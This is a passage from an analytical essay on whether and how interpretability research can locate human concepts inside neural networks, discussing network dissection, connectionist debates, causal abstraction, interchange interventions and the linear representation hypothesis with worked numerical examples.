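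2. For each concept, they look for one matching item in the network, such as a unit or a direction.
3. They treat a good match as evidence that the network has the same divisions as the list.
4. But a good match can also occur in a network with different divisions, or with no such parts at all.
5. So researchers have assumed the one-to-one mirror, not discovered it.

Premises 1 to 3 describe a practice, and most of the critics object to one of them in particular.

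### Freiesleben's three assumptions

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, mainly attacks premise 3. He examines an argument he considers widespread in machine learning: networks now do things that only people could do before, people do them with concepts, so networks must have developed the same concepts and stored them somewhere inside. He finds three assumptions behind it.

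He accepts the assumption that networks work well. Training usually finds a good predictor, at least when new data resemble the training data, though nobody has proved that it must.

Freiesleben finds mixed evidence that networks learn human concepts, and concludes that they probably learn both human and non-human ones. Researchers can reuse parts of a trained image network for a new task with little extra data, which shows that the network learned something more general than the quirks of its first dataset, though not necessarily human concepts. A network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes might use their shape, their pleats and laces, a fine texture that people ignore, or the background colours in its dataset. Noise that people cannot see can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, which suggests that the classifier relies partly on patterns people don't use.

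Freiesleben considers the evidence very weak for the last assumption, that single units represent the human concepts. He says that a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. Network dissection, which produced the "airplane" unit, tests only the first condition. It compares the region that activates a unit with the region people have labelled, and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. A score of 4% counts as a match, which two regions of equal size reach when they share a thirteenth of their area. Even the best examples scored no more than 30%, and in one network up to 37 units matched "airplane". Freiesleben also finds the effects of removing units too small to show that single units represent concepts.

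His conditions apply to any part of a model, including combinations of units. A direction could therefore meet both even if no single unit did, so his conclusion about units may not hold for directions.

### Concepts missing from the list

Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, argues against premise 1. He applies the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument to network dissection's fixed list of labels. Van Fraassen argues that the best available hypothesis may be false because the true one may not be among those considered. Concept activation vectors are less restricted than a fixed list, since users choose the examples, but the same examples can still fit several concepts. In Freiesleben's example, basketballs are the only orange objects in a dataset, so a vector for "basketball" might actually be a vector for "orange".

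Räz also doubts that researchers can identify concepts one at a time. He cites research by Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues on colour words, which found that when a language has more of them, the boundaries between the others move too. If a layer has limited room for concepts, what it treats as "dog" may similarly depend on everything else it has to distinguish. Räz offers this as an analogy and notes that researchers dispute the theory of compression behind it.

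He still thinks researchers can make progress by applying several imperfect methods to the same network and checking whether they agree. Agreement would help less with the bad-lot problem, because methods that start from the same list all miss what it leaves out. Freiesleben counts Räz among those who find the evidence for single units compelling, but in the 2022 paper Räz takes it as known that concepts have distributed representations, possibly across several layers.

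### Smolensky's coffee

Premise 2 was already controversial in the 1980s, in a debate about connectionism, the use of neural networks as models of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought requires a "language of thought", whose symbols combine as words do, and that connectionist models lack one. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* explains that, on this view, a complex symbol literally contains simpler symbols, much as a written sentence contains words. The same symbol for coffee would then occur in "cup with coffee" and in "can with coffee".

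Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, denied that a network needs any such item. Subtracting the activation pattern for "cup without coffee" from the pattern for "cup with coffee" leaves a pattern that represents coffee as it occurs in a cup, rather than coffee in general. Doing the same for a can or a tree with coffee leaves a different pattern. The table illustrates this with five invented features. For simplicity, each feature has its own unit, and a 1 means that adding coffee switches the feature on.

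| Feature | In a cup | In a can | On a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard beans | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red berries on a branch | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The cup and can patterns share the burnt smell (cosine 0.41), and the can and tree patterns share the beans (0.5). The cup and tree patterns have nothing in common.

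A researcher could still find a "coffee direction" here. Averaging the three columns and multiplying by 3 gives the weights 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1. Coffee then scores 4 in a cup, 4 in a can and 3 on a tree. A probe with these weights and a threshold of 2.5 accepts all three and rejects a porcelain cup of tea, which scores 2 for its hot brown liquid. Smolensky's example is therefore compatible with linear readability, but it rules out a consistent offset, because adding the average pattern to an empty cup would represent hot liquid with some beans and berries in it. The example also supports premise 4, since the probe matches "coffee" well even though the network has three coffee patterns rather than one.

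Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that if the units for John, loves and Mary are active, nothing indicates who loves whom, as von der Malsburg (2023) recounts in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism*. Smolensky describes a general solution for representing the structure of thoughts in networks, the tensor product, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*. Each role and each thing that fills it gets a vector. The method binds a role to its filler by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, then adds up the results for all the role-filler pairs.

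Suppose that John is (1, 1), Mary is (1, −1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "John loves Mary" becomes (2, 0, 0, 2) and "Mary loves John" becomes (2, 0, 0, −2). No single unit represents John, but the lover can be recovered from each sentence by weighting the first two numbers by the lover vector and adding them, then doing the same with the last two. The result is (2, 2) for the first sentence, which is twice John, and (2, −2) for the second, which is twice Mary. The code therefore preserves who loves whom without separate carriers, as Hinton and colleagues' code does for kinds of ape, so an objection to separate carriers does not apply to it.

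### The affinity with Wittgenstein

Some philosophers have noticed that Smolensky's account resembles Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Wittgenstein held that the uses of a word need not share any single feature. They may overlap like the resemblances in a family, where two members have the same nose and two others the same walk. Smolensky used the phrase "family resemblance" for his coffee patterns. In 1993 Stephen Mills argued that the two accounts complement each other, with connectionism explaining what Wittgenstein had described. On both accounts, a word or pattern gets its meaning from its uses in context, and learners acquire rule-like habits through training, without first having explicit rules. Von der Malsburg makes a related complaint about both sides of the 1980s debate. He says they labelled their symbols and units in ways that observers could understand, but that in a working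 system the symbols and units would have to get their meaning from their place in the whole.

The affinity makes premise 2 look less natural, but it is weak evidence about any particular network. Wittgenstein was describing how people use words, and different mechanisms could produce the same use. Family resemblance is also compatible with a single direction, because a weighted sum with a threshold, such as the coffee probe, is one of the simplest ways to recognise a category whose members share no common feature.

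### Many propositions in the same weights

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, attack premise 2 for beliefs instead of concepts. They argue that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate, meaningful states that can each cause something. In their example, a butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he infers that the butler is lying. Either belief would be enough for the inference, but people ordinarily assume there is a fact about which one he used.

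To show how a system could lack such states, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They stopped training when its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. Its 68 connection weights and 5 biases together stored all the answers. They trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no part of B corresponded to the extra proposition. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition that dogs have fur helped cause a particular output.

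*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism, here the thesis that there are no beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues argue only that if models like theirs are right about human memory, eliminativism is true. Their point about storage holds whether or not human memory works like these models.

Network A also answered correctly that cats have legs and don't have scales, although neither proposition was in its training set. The input codes for dogs, cats and fish all differ from one another in four of eight digits, so similarity between the codes doesn't explain why the network answered that cats have legs, as it did for dogs but not for fish. It seems to have learned something about how the facts are related, without storing any of them in a separate place.

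Ramsey and colleagues concede that discovering a hidden code with separate items would seriously undermine their argument. The philosopher Andy Clark replied that separate states may appear at a higher level of description, for instance as clusters of activation patterns. The weights may look like a jumble even if the patterns they produce fall into distinct groups.

Ramsey and colleagues consider a similar proposal, that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of the four hidden units when the network receives that proposition. They answer that beliefs last for years, while a pattern lasts only as long as its input. A disposition to produce the pattern does last, but it can't act separately from the network's other dispositions, because they all depend on the same weights. This is a fair answer about beliefs, but it is much weaker against concept localisation, which usually concerns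 what is active while the network processes a particular input. If the patterns for dogs form a separate cluster, that region can be the carrier for "dog", regardless of how the weights are arranged.

In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich answers another of Clark's replies, that a belief causes an action if the person would not have acted without it, so nobody has to find a separate part for the belief. Stich objects that this test fails when another belief would have had the same effect. Clouseau may have used only his belief about the train, but without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. Freiesleben's test of removing a unit has the same problem. If 37 units respond to aeroplanes, removing one may change little even if the network normally uses it.

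### Smith's two targets

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, updated the argument in 2024 by criticising what he called the strong feature hypothesis. It combines the claim that everything a network represents is a direction in activation space with the claim that each direction stands for something people can understand. If both were true, a long enough catalogue of directions would describe the network completely. Smith separates the claims because either could be true without the other. A network might work entirely with directions that people can't interpret, or it might have interpretable representations in some more complicated format.

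Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but he draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation to argue against the claim that they represent everything this way. The chess program AlphaZero might choose one move over another because its search through possible continuations gave better results for that move. It would then have a variable for its decision, but perhaps no explicit representation of the reasons. Smith also argues that some knowledge has to be tacit, because a system that looked up a rule for every step would also need a rule for applying each rule.

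He objects to the claim that every direction is interpretable because a direction might do an internal job, like the variable that counts repetitions in a computer program. Nobody could explain such a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. He also doubts that the world comes in simple concepts. "Dog" might be one concept or a combination of breeds, and it isn't obvious which a network should use.

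One of Smith's examples supports premise 4 particularly well. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A sparse autoencoder with spare capacity could instead learn nine directions, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Each direction would match its label perfectly, but the nine together would misrepresent how the network separates colour from shape.

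In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident that the strong hypothesis was wrong, and that the field had since moved away from it. He still considers sparse autoencoders useful for exploration.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and question whether there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without treating one level as the real one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a division of a network by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. They also warn that "feature" can mean either something inside the network or the property it represents. This ambiguity makes premise 3 easy to overlook, because readers can mistake a list of represented properties for a list of the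 network's parts.

### A presupposition or a bias?

Researchers who localise concepts can reply that looking for a match doesn't assume that there is one. Network dissection, for example, can fail to find a match. According to Freiesleben, only about a quarter of the concepts in its dataset matched any unit in the network that the method's developers considered most interpretable, even though the threshold for a match was low. A method that presupposed a unit for every concept could not have produced this result. Freiesleben himself says he would accept that a network represents concepts in units if someone showed him units that met both his conditions, so he too treats the question as empirical.

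For an individual finding, premises 1 and 2 describe a bias in what researchers look for. Researchers who search only for human concepts will find no others, and Freiesleben warns that this invites confirmation bias. But the finding that a unit responds to dogs remains true even if people could name nothing else in the network. Sparse autoencoders reduce the bias by starting without a list of concepts, though it can return when people name the results.

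Some further inferences do depend on the one-to-one mirror. Smith describes one in which some researchers infer that many more features remain to be found, because a language model can state facts for which no feature has been found. This follows only if each piece of knowledge has its own direction. Otherwise, the missing features might equally be evidence that the model stores some facts in another way. The proposal to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one rests on the same assumption. If some of the model's goals are tacit, a complete list could still omit them.

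A researcher can keep the bias from becoming a presupposition by specifying in advance which results would count as not finding the concept. Very few results would count as not finding it if the threshold is 4% and any number of units can match.

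## The view that localisation needs only a causal correspondence

Researchers who intervene on a network can say beforehand what result would show that they haven't found a concept. For example, if some activations represent whether the subject of a sentence is singular, then changing them should change whether a language model continues with "is" or "are". If the continuation stays the same, the claim about those activations was wrong. On the view based on such tests, a researcher has located a concept once some internal state carries information about it and the network uses that information, even if similar concepts, such as cat and dog, don't have similar activations.

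### Information, use and error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) took three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and designed an experiment for each. On these criteria, activations represent a property of the input, for a given task, if they carry information about the property, the system uses this information to perform the task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. She regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition.

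The information criterion concerns the mutual information between the property Z and the activations h,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations. If half the subjects are singular, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a layer from which one can always tell the number carries the whole bit. A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows that the information is there. But tree rings carry information about a tree's age too, and as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, a system can have high mutual information with something without any state that represents it.

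To apply the use criterion, the researcher reduces the information about the property, leaves everything else in the activations unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. Without information about number, it should choose each about half the time. If it instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the output may be worse for the task, but the intervention has damaged something other than the information about number.

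Nobody knows in advance how later layers extract information from the activations, so Harding uses probes to represent the ways they might. An intervention must make the output of every plausible probe for the property less certain, while leaving the outputs of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. She suggests counting only small, linear probes as plausible, but allows that this constraint may be wrong for a given model. This choice of probes adds an assumption about the format of the information that her criteria don't contain. The criteria also don't require each property to have its own activations, since she expects the same activations to carry information about several properties.

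To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. If so, correcting the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

The philosopher Cameron Yetman leaves out this last criterion in *Representation in large language models* (2025), arguing that accuracy alone doesn't explain success. For a driver who stays on the highways, a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right is as good as a perfect one. He instead requires that a system can exploit the information a state carries, that doing so enables robust behaviour, and that the state helps cause that behaviour. A state may carry information because it correlates with something, as smoke does with fire, or because its structure corresponds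 to something, as a map's does to a city. On his account, a structure-preserving map is one way for a state to carry information, but not the only one.

### The case for intervening

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. Millière and Buckner explain why with an analogy in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. If someone throws wooden letters into a pond, an observer with good enough instruments might work out from the ripples which word they spelled, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

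The simplest intervention is to disable some units, but Millière and Buckner consider this too blunt when each unit helps to represent many things. A more targeted method, iterative nullspace projection, removes a property from the whole layer. The researcher fits a linear probe with weights w and subtracts the part of each activation vector that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w.

Now w·h′ is 0 for every input, so this probe can no longer distinguish between them. Other directions may carry the same information, so the researcher fits a new probe to what is left and repeats the procedure until linear probes can no longer detect that information. If the model then makes more mistakes matching verbs to subjects, it was probably using the information about number.

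Activation patching lets researchers predict a particular wrong answer, whereas removing information lets them predict only that the model will do worse. A researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activations replaced by the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris", an answer that random damage is unlikely to produce, that component carries information that helps determine which capital the model names.

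### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction extends this test from a single component to a hypothesis about the whole computation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces it with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b and then adds c. Testing this hypothesis requires four things.

1. The network, which turns an input into activations at each location and then into an output.
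2. The algorithm, which has variables and a rule for each. Here the rules are S = a + b and T = S + c, where T is the output.
3. A map τ from network states to values of the variables. It specifies that location L₁ corresponds to S and which activations there correspond to which number.
4. The requirement that intervening on the network and then applying τ gives the same result as applying τ and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

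Take the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6). To intervene on the network, the researcher runs it on the base but replaces the activations at L₁ with those from the source. The later layers compute an output from this mixture, and τ translates it into a number. To take the other route, the researcher translates the base into a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and S = 3, sets S to its value for the source, which is 9, and gets T = 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output must also be 12. In symbols, with x for the base and x′ for the source,

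τ(N(x; L₁ ← L₁(x′))) = A(τ(x); S ← S(x′)),

where N is the network's result after the swap and A the algorithm's. Such a swap is an interchange intervention. A complete test also needs a second location, L₂, for the value of c. Replacing its contents with those from the source should give 1 + 2 + 6 = 9.

The equation has to hold for every pair of base and source, and with three digits there are 1,000 × 1,000 pairs. Swaps have an advantage over setting activations to zero because they insert only values that the network itself produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only interventions of this kind.

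L₁ may also vary with c, and a probe may be able to read c there. The algorithm still holds as long as the later layers take c from somewhere else. Geiger and colleagues consider this an advantage because an algorithm with only a few connections can then describe a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

They applied the method to models that judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every silly professor sells not every book" neither implies nor contradicts the same sentence with "chair" in place of "book". Their algorithm compares matching phrases and combines the results step by step. A model based on BERT classified 88% of the hardest test pairs correctly and partly matched this algorithm, while a simpler network classified 46% correctly and showed no such match. So the method can fail to find an algorithm,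 at least when each variable has to match a vector at a particular location in the network.

### Partial matches and rotated subspaces

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. Researchers therefore report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The table shows what this accuracy would be in the adding network for different possible contents of L₁, assuming all digits are equally common and the network adds correctly.

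| What later layers take from L₁ | Output after the swap | Accuracy for "L₁ holds S" |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 100% |
| a and b, not yet added | 12 | 100% |
| a only | 9 | 10% |
| a, b and c | 15 | 10% |
| nothing | 6 | 6.7% |

Wrong hypotheses score above zero because some swaps give the predicted answer by coincidence. For instance, if L₁ holds only a, the output is right whenever b is the same in both inputs. The more troubling result, in the second row, is that a location that merely passes on a and b also gets 100%, because τ can do the addition itself by mapping the pair (4, 5) to 9. The test confirms that later layers depend on the contents of L₁ only through their sum, but not that the network has already computed the sum there.

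In the original version of the method, each variable corresponds to its own set of neurons, and the sets do not overlap. This is the separate-carrier claim applied to groups of neurons. Distributed representations may violate it, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also describes interventions on variables that are spread over several units. In these interventions, a researcher converts the activations to new coordinates, swaps some of the coordinates, and converts the result back (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025).

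Suppose that a layer has two units, h₁ = S + 2c and h₂ = 2S − c, and that the next layer outputs (3h₁ + h₂)/5, which equals S + c. The base input has S = 3 and c = 3, which gives the activations (9, 3), and the source has S = 9 and c = 6, which gives (21, 12). If S takes its source value and c keeps its base value, the algorithm predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. Swapping in only the source's first unit gives (21, 3) and an output of 13.2, while swapping in only the second gives (9, 12) and an output of 7.8, so neither unit alone carries S. But h₁ + 2h₂ is always 5S and 2h₁ − h₂ is always 5c, so S can be changed independently of c by using the direction (1, 2) for S and the perpendicular direction (2, −1) for c. Changing h₁ + 2h₂ from 15 to the source's 45, while keeping 2h₁ − h₂ at 15, gives the activations (15, 15) and the predicted output of 12.

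Distributed alignment search finds such directions without using the formulas. It starts with some rotation of the layer's axes, swaps the first few rotated coordinates between inputs, and compares the outputs with the algorithm's predictions. It then adjusts the rotation to reduce the errors and repeats, leaving the network's weights unchanged. The researcher chooses how many coordinates to swap. Single neurons are the special case that needs no rotation. A weaker form of the separate-carrier claim still holds, because each variable needs rotated coordinates of its own. The restriction to rotations matters because Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted maps, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm.

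### What each kind of evidence supports

Researchers can conclude more from an intervention than it supports, even when the intervention is convincing. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by whether they concern observations, interventions or counterfactuals, a distinction drawn by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is activations that might explain why a model refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway.

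| Evidence | Question | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do the activations predict refusal? | Refusal is readable from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work against new jailbreaks |
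| Counterfactual | For this successful jailbreak, which change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on this run | The same change would work for other prompts |

Activation patching shows that changing a component is enough to change the output. Joshi and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the component necessary or unique, because another route through the network might have the same effect. Inspector Clouseau's two beliefs about the hotel and the train raise the same difficulty. Joshi and colleagues also caution that a steering vector that makes a model more polite gives a researcher control over politeness, but may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. To show that the model has a variable for politeness, they would want the effect to carry over to other data and to be confined to a specific subspace.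 Ideally, they would also want a causal abstraction in which interventions on the vector combine properly with the rest of the computation.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They call these gaps between claim and evidence "potential" because they had to infer the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use only by convention.

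Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims about individual activations. As Geiger and colleagues note, a neural network is a closed system that researchers can observe and control completely. They can rerun the same jailbreak with one activation changed and see what the model does. It is harder to test a claim about a concept, such as the claim that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful and everything else had stayed the same. A researcher first has to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm, and the map τ is supposed to specify that change.

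### The structure that a causal map preserves

The requirement that the two routes agree has the same form as the algebraic condition f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). In both cases, applying an operation and then the map gives the same result as applying the map and then the corresponding operation. In causal abstraction the operations are interventions, so the map τ is a homomorphism in this sense, although, like a probe, it runs from activations to variables. Interchange-intervention accuracy measures how nearly the condition holds, much as similarity analysis measures how nearly distances are preserved. The causal view therefore still assumes a structure-preserving map, but the structure preserved is causal relations among variables rather than similarity among concepts.

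A causal correspondence and a match in distances can each occur without the other. Suppose L₁ has 19 units, one for each possible value of S from 0 to 18, and later layers look up the answer from whichever unit is active. In this local code, the activations for 9 are as far from those for 8 as from those for 0, yet every swap gives the predicted output. Suppose instead that a single unit's activation equals S, but no later layer uses it. The distances between activations then match the differences between the numbers exactly, but only 6.7% of swaps give the predicted output.

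On the causal view, relations among concepts matter only if they are part of the algorithm. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions also changes its output for gorillas. An algorithm might explain this with a variable for "ape" that both animals switch on. Testing that algorithm would show whether the network uses the fact that chimpanzees and gorillas are both apes. Testing an algorithm that maps each animal directly to its favourite food would not show this, even if the activations for the two animals were nearly identical.

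This replacement is practical because a researcher can test the causal correspondence by its effects on the output, without separately having to justify a measure of distance. But someone still has to propose the algorithm, and if its variables are human concepts, the search is open to the same bias as a search for units that match a list of labels.

### A claim about a single concept

Most localisation claims concern one concept, such as "dog", and don't specify an algorithm, but they still need a small one: a variable with at least two values (dog and not dog), inputs that set it, and outputs that depend on it. For example, a model might read a description of a cat and answer questions about the animal. If a researcher swaps in the supposed dog state from another description, the model should answer that the animal barks. It should also say that the animal's young are called puppies, because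 a state that represented only barking would change the first answer but not the second.

Both answers would also change if the state represented which animal it was, not just whether it was a dog. To distinguish these possibilities, the researcher can swap the states for a cat and a horse. Neither is a dog, so if the state represents only "dog", the answers should stay the same. If the model's answer for the cat's young changes to "foals", the state represents more than "dog". So the claim requires comparisons with other concepts even though it mentions only one.

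The number of tasks the researcher tries also matters. Harding's criteria are relative to a task, so success with questions about barking shows only that the model represents "dog" for the task of answering them. Yetman objects that a representation should help explain behaviour wherever the thing represented is relevant, just as a map of Toronto helps with journeys between any two points in the city. By his standard, the same state should also help explain how the model translates a sentence about a dog or continues a story about one.

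Finally, the researcher has to decide what should stay unchanged. Harding's test requires an intervention on one property to leave all others roughly unchanged. She recognises that this is hard when properties are correlated, and with "dog" and "animal" it can be impossible. An intervention that makes a model take a lorry for a dog should also make it take the lorry for an animal. A change in the probe for "animal" therefore supports the claim that "dog" has been located, while a change in the lorry's represented colour would count against it. To draw this distinction, the researcher has to know that every dog is an animal, but doesn't need to know anything about activation distances.

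## The view that activations do preserve the structure of concepts

If similar concepts have similar activations, that would help explain how networks generalise from one concept to others like it. Interventions can locate a concept without such a match between concepts and activations, but some philosophers think that representation requires one. Interpretability researchers rely on a limited version of it whenever they expect the same vector to turn "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman".

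### Representing by shared structure

Structural theories of representation start from the example of maps, where if one dot lies to the left of another, the first town lies west of the second. The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie hold that the parts of a representation correspond one-to-one to parts of the thing represented, and that a relation among the parts of the representation corresponds to a relation among the parts of the thing. In the terms used here, this is a one-to-one homomorphism from the representation to the world. Paul Churchland applied a similar idea to whole sets of activation patterns. On his view, the pattern for cat represents cats because of its place among the patterns for dogs, cars and everything else. If he is right, locating "cat" presupposes something about the other concepts.

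Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet the structural condition. They cite tests by Patel and Pavlick on GPT-3, a 2020 model trained only on text. The researchers showed it grids of zeros containing a single 1, along with sample answers about where the 1 was. After examples with only northerly and easterly positions, GPT-3 could also answer for south and west, and it could still do so when the researchers rotated all the directions. After examples that paired names for reds with numerical colour values, it could predict the values for blues. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Abdou and colleagues, who found that the vectors for colour words in text-only models partly match people's judgements of which colours look alike.

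The colour-word finding is the most direct evidence of the three, since GPT-3's answers show only that its outputs respect the relations between directions or colours. A model could produce those answers without having similar activations for similar colours. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite the analogy in which the step from man to king is about the same as the step from woman to queen. Such analogies are less reliable than this example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of word vectors completed 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

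Goldstein and Levinstein concede that structure alone doesn't settle what a state refers to, because different sets of things can have the same structure. They would combine structure with other conditions, such as carrying information and affecting the output, which they think language models also meet. On this version of the view, a structural match supplements the causal tests.

### Facchin's objection

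The philosopher Marco Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, denies that findings of this kind show structural representations. He is writing about brains, and his opponents hold that structural representations are working parts of the brain's mechanisms. On the standard account, a structural representation must resemble its target in structure, guide action through that resemblance even when the target is absent, and allow the system to detect errors.

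Facchin accepts that the set of a brain region's possible responses can be structurally similar to a set of stimuli. But the account requires a single representation to resemble its target, and he argues that a set of responses isn't one. All the dots on a map exist at once, whereas a brain region has only one pattern of activity at a time. The patterns for cat and dog therefore can't be parts of one map in the brain. The table of dissimilarities that researchers calculate from the patterns isn't in the brain either. He also warns that two patterns may be alike because the brain is doing the same thing with both stimuli. A smiling face and a puppy might produce similar activity because the person judges both to be pleasant.

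He leaves room for a weaker claim, that each pattern gets its content from its place in the set, roughly as Churchland proposed. He calls such patterns "carriers of structural contents". The weaker claim is enough for the question about localisation, because a homomorphism from concepts to activation patterns requires only that the relations hold among the patterns, whether or not the patterns ever occur together. The argument from timing is also weaker for a language model's output vectors. The model stores one for every word it can produce and compares its current activations with all of them each time it predicts a word.

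### The strong, weak and causal forms

The linear representation hypothesis is the most common version of the structural assumption in interpretability research. Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised it in 2022 when they claimed that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 5 papers that had used the term by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. They distinguish three forms of the hypothesis.

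The strong form, which comes from Lewis Smith, is that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak form is that some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) relaxes the strong form to "all or the vast majority", which a few exceptions would not refute. Lee and colleagues consider the original strong form refuted, for example by models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Yao and colleagues point out that a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so it refutes the claim about directions but not a claim about subspaces.

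Neither form implies that activations mirror the similarities among concepts. A local code, with one unit per concept, satisfies even the strong form but puts all concepts equally far apart. The causal form comes closer to implying this, because it concerns how the activations change when one concept changes and the others stay the same.

### Three senses of "linear" and one inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch developed the causal form in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). They began with pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as king and queen. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, a concept can then be linear in three senses:

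1. Subspace: the differences between the words in each pair all lie in a shared subspace, in the simplest case along one direction.
2. Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept.
3. Intervention: adding a vector changes the concept.

A language model's last step shows how these are related. If x is the final activation vector for a text and g(y) is the output vector for a candidate word y, the model gives y the probability

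P(y | x) = exp(x·g(y)) / Σ exp(x·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all candidates. This formula is called softmax. The sum cancels when one divides the probability of queen by that of king, which leaves

ln [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = x · (g(queen) − g(king)).

In an invented two-dimensional model, the output vectors are (0,0) for king, (2,1) for queen, (1,2) for the French *roi* and (3,3) for *reine*. The step from male to female is (2,1) in both languages, so gender is linear in the subspace sense. By the formula above, x·(2,1) gives the log-odds of the female word over the male one in either language, so the same numbers also serve as a probe.

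However, they work poorly as interventions. Adding (2,1) to x raises the log-odds of the female word by 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, but it also raises the log-odds of French over English by 2·1 + 1·2 = 4. Adding (2,−1) raises the log-odds of the female word by 3 and leaves the log-odds of French unchanged, so the vector for changing gender alone differs from the one for measuring it.

Gender and language are "causally separable", meaning that one can change either without changing the other. Park and colleagues looked for an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, that makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular. They called it the causal inner product. In the example, one such rule is

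⟨(a,b), (c,d)⟩ = (5ac − 4ad − 4bc + 5bd) / 3.

This inner product gives 0 for (2,1) and (1,2), whose ordinary dot product is 4. It also lets us convert a step between words into an intervention by multiplying the step by the matrix with rows (5,−4)/3 and (−4,5)/3. This turns the gender step (2,1) into (2,−1), which changes gender alone, and the language step (1,2) into (−1,2), which changes language alone. With the right inner product, one direction per concept is enough for all three senses. Park and colleagues make their choice of lengths and angles explicit and give a reason for it. Yao and colleagues later proved that converting probes into displacements always requires such a choice. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the practical appeal of making separable concepts perpendicular, which is that researchers can ideally steer one without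 side effects on the others.

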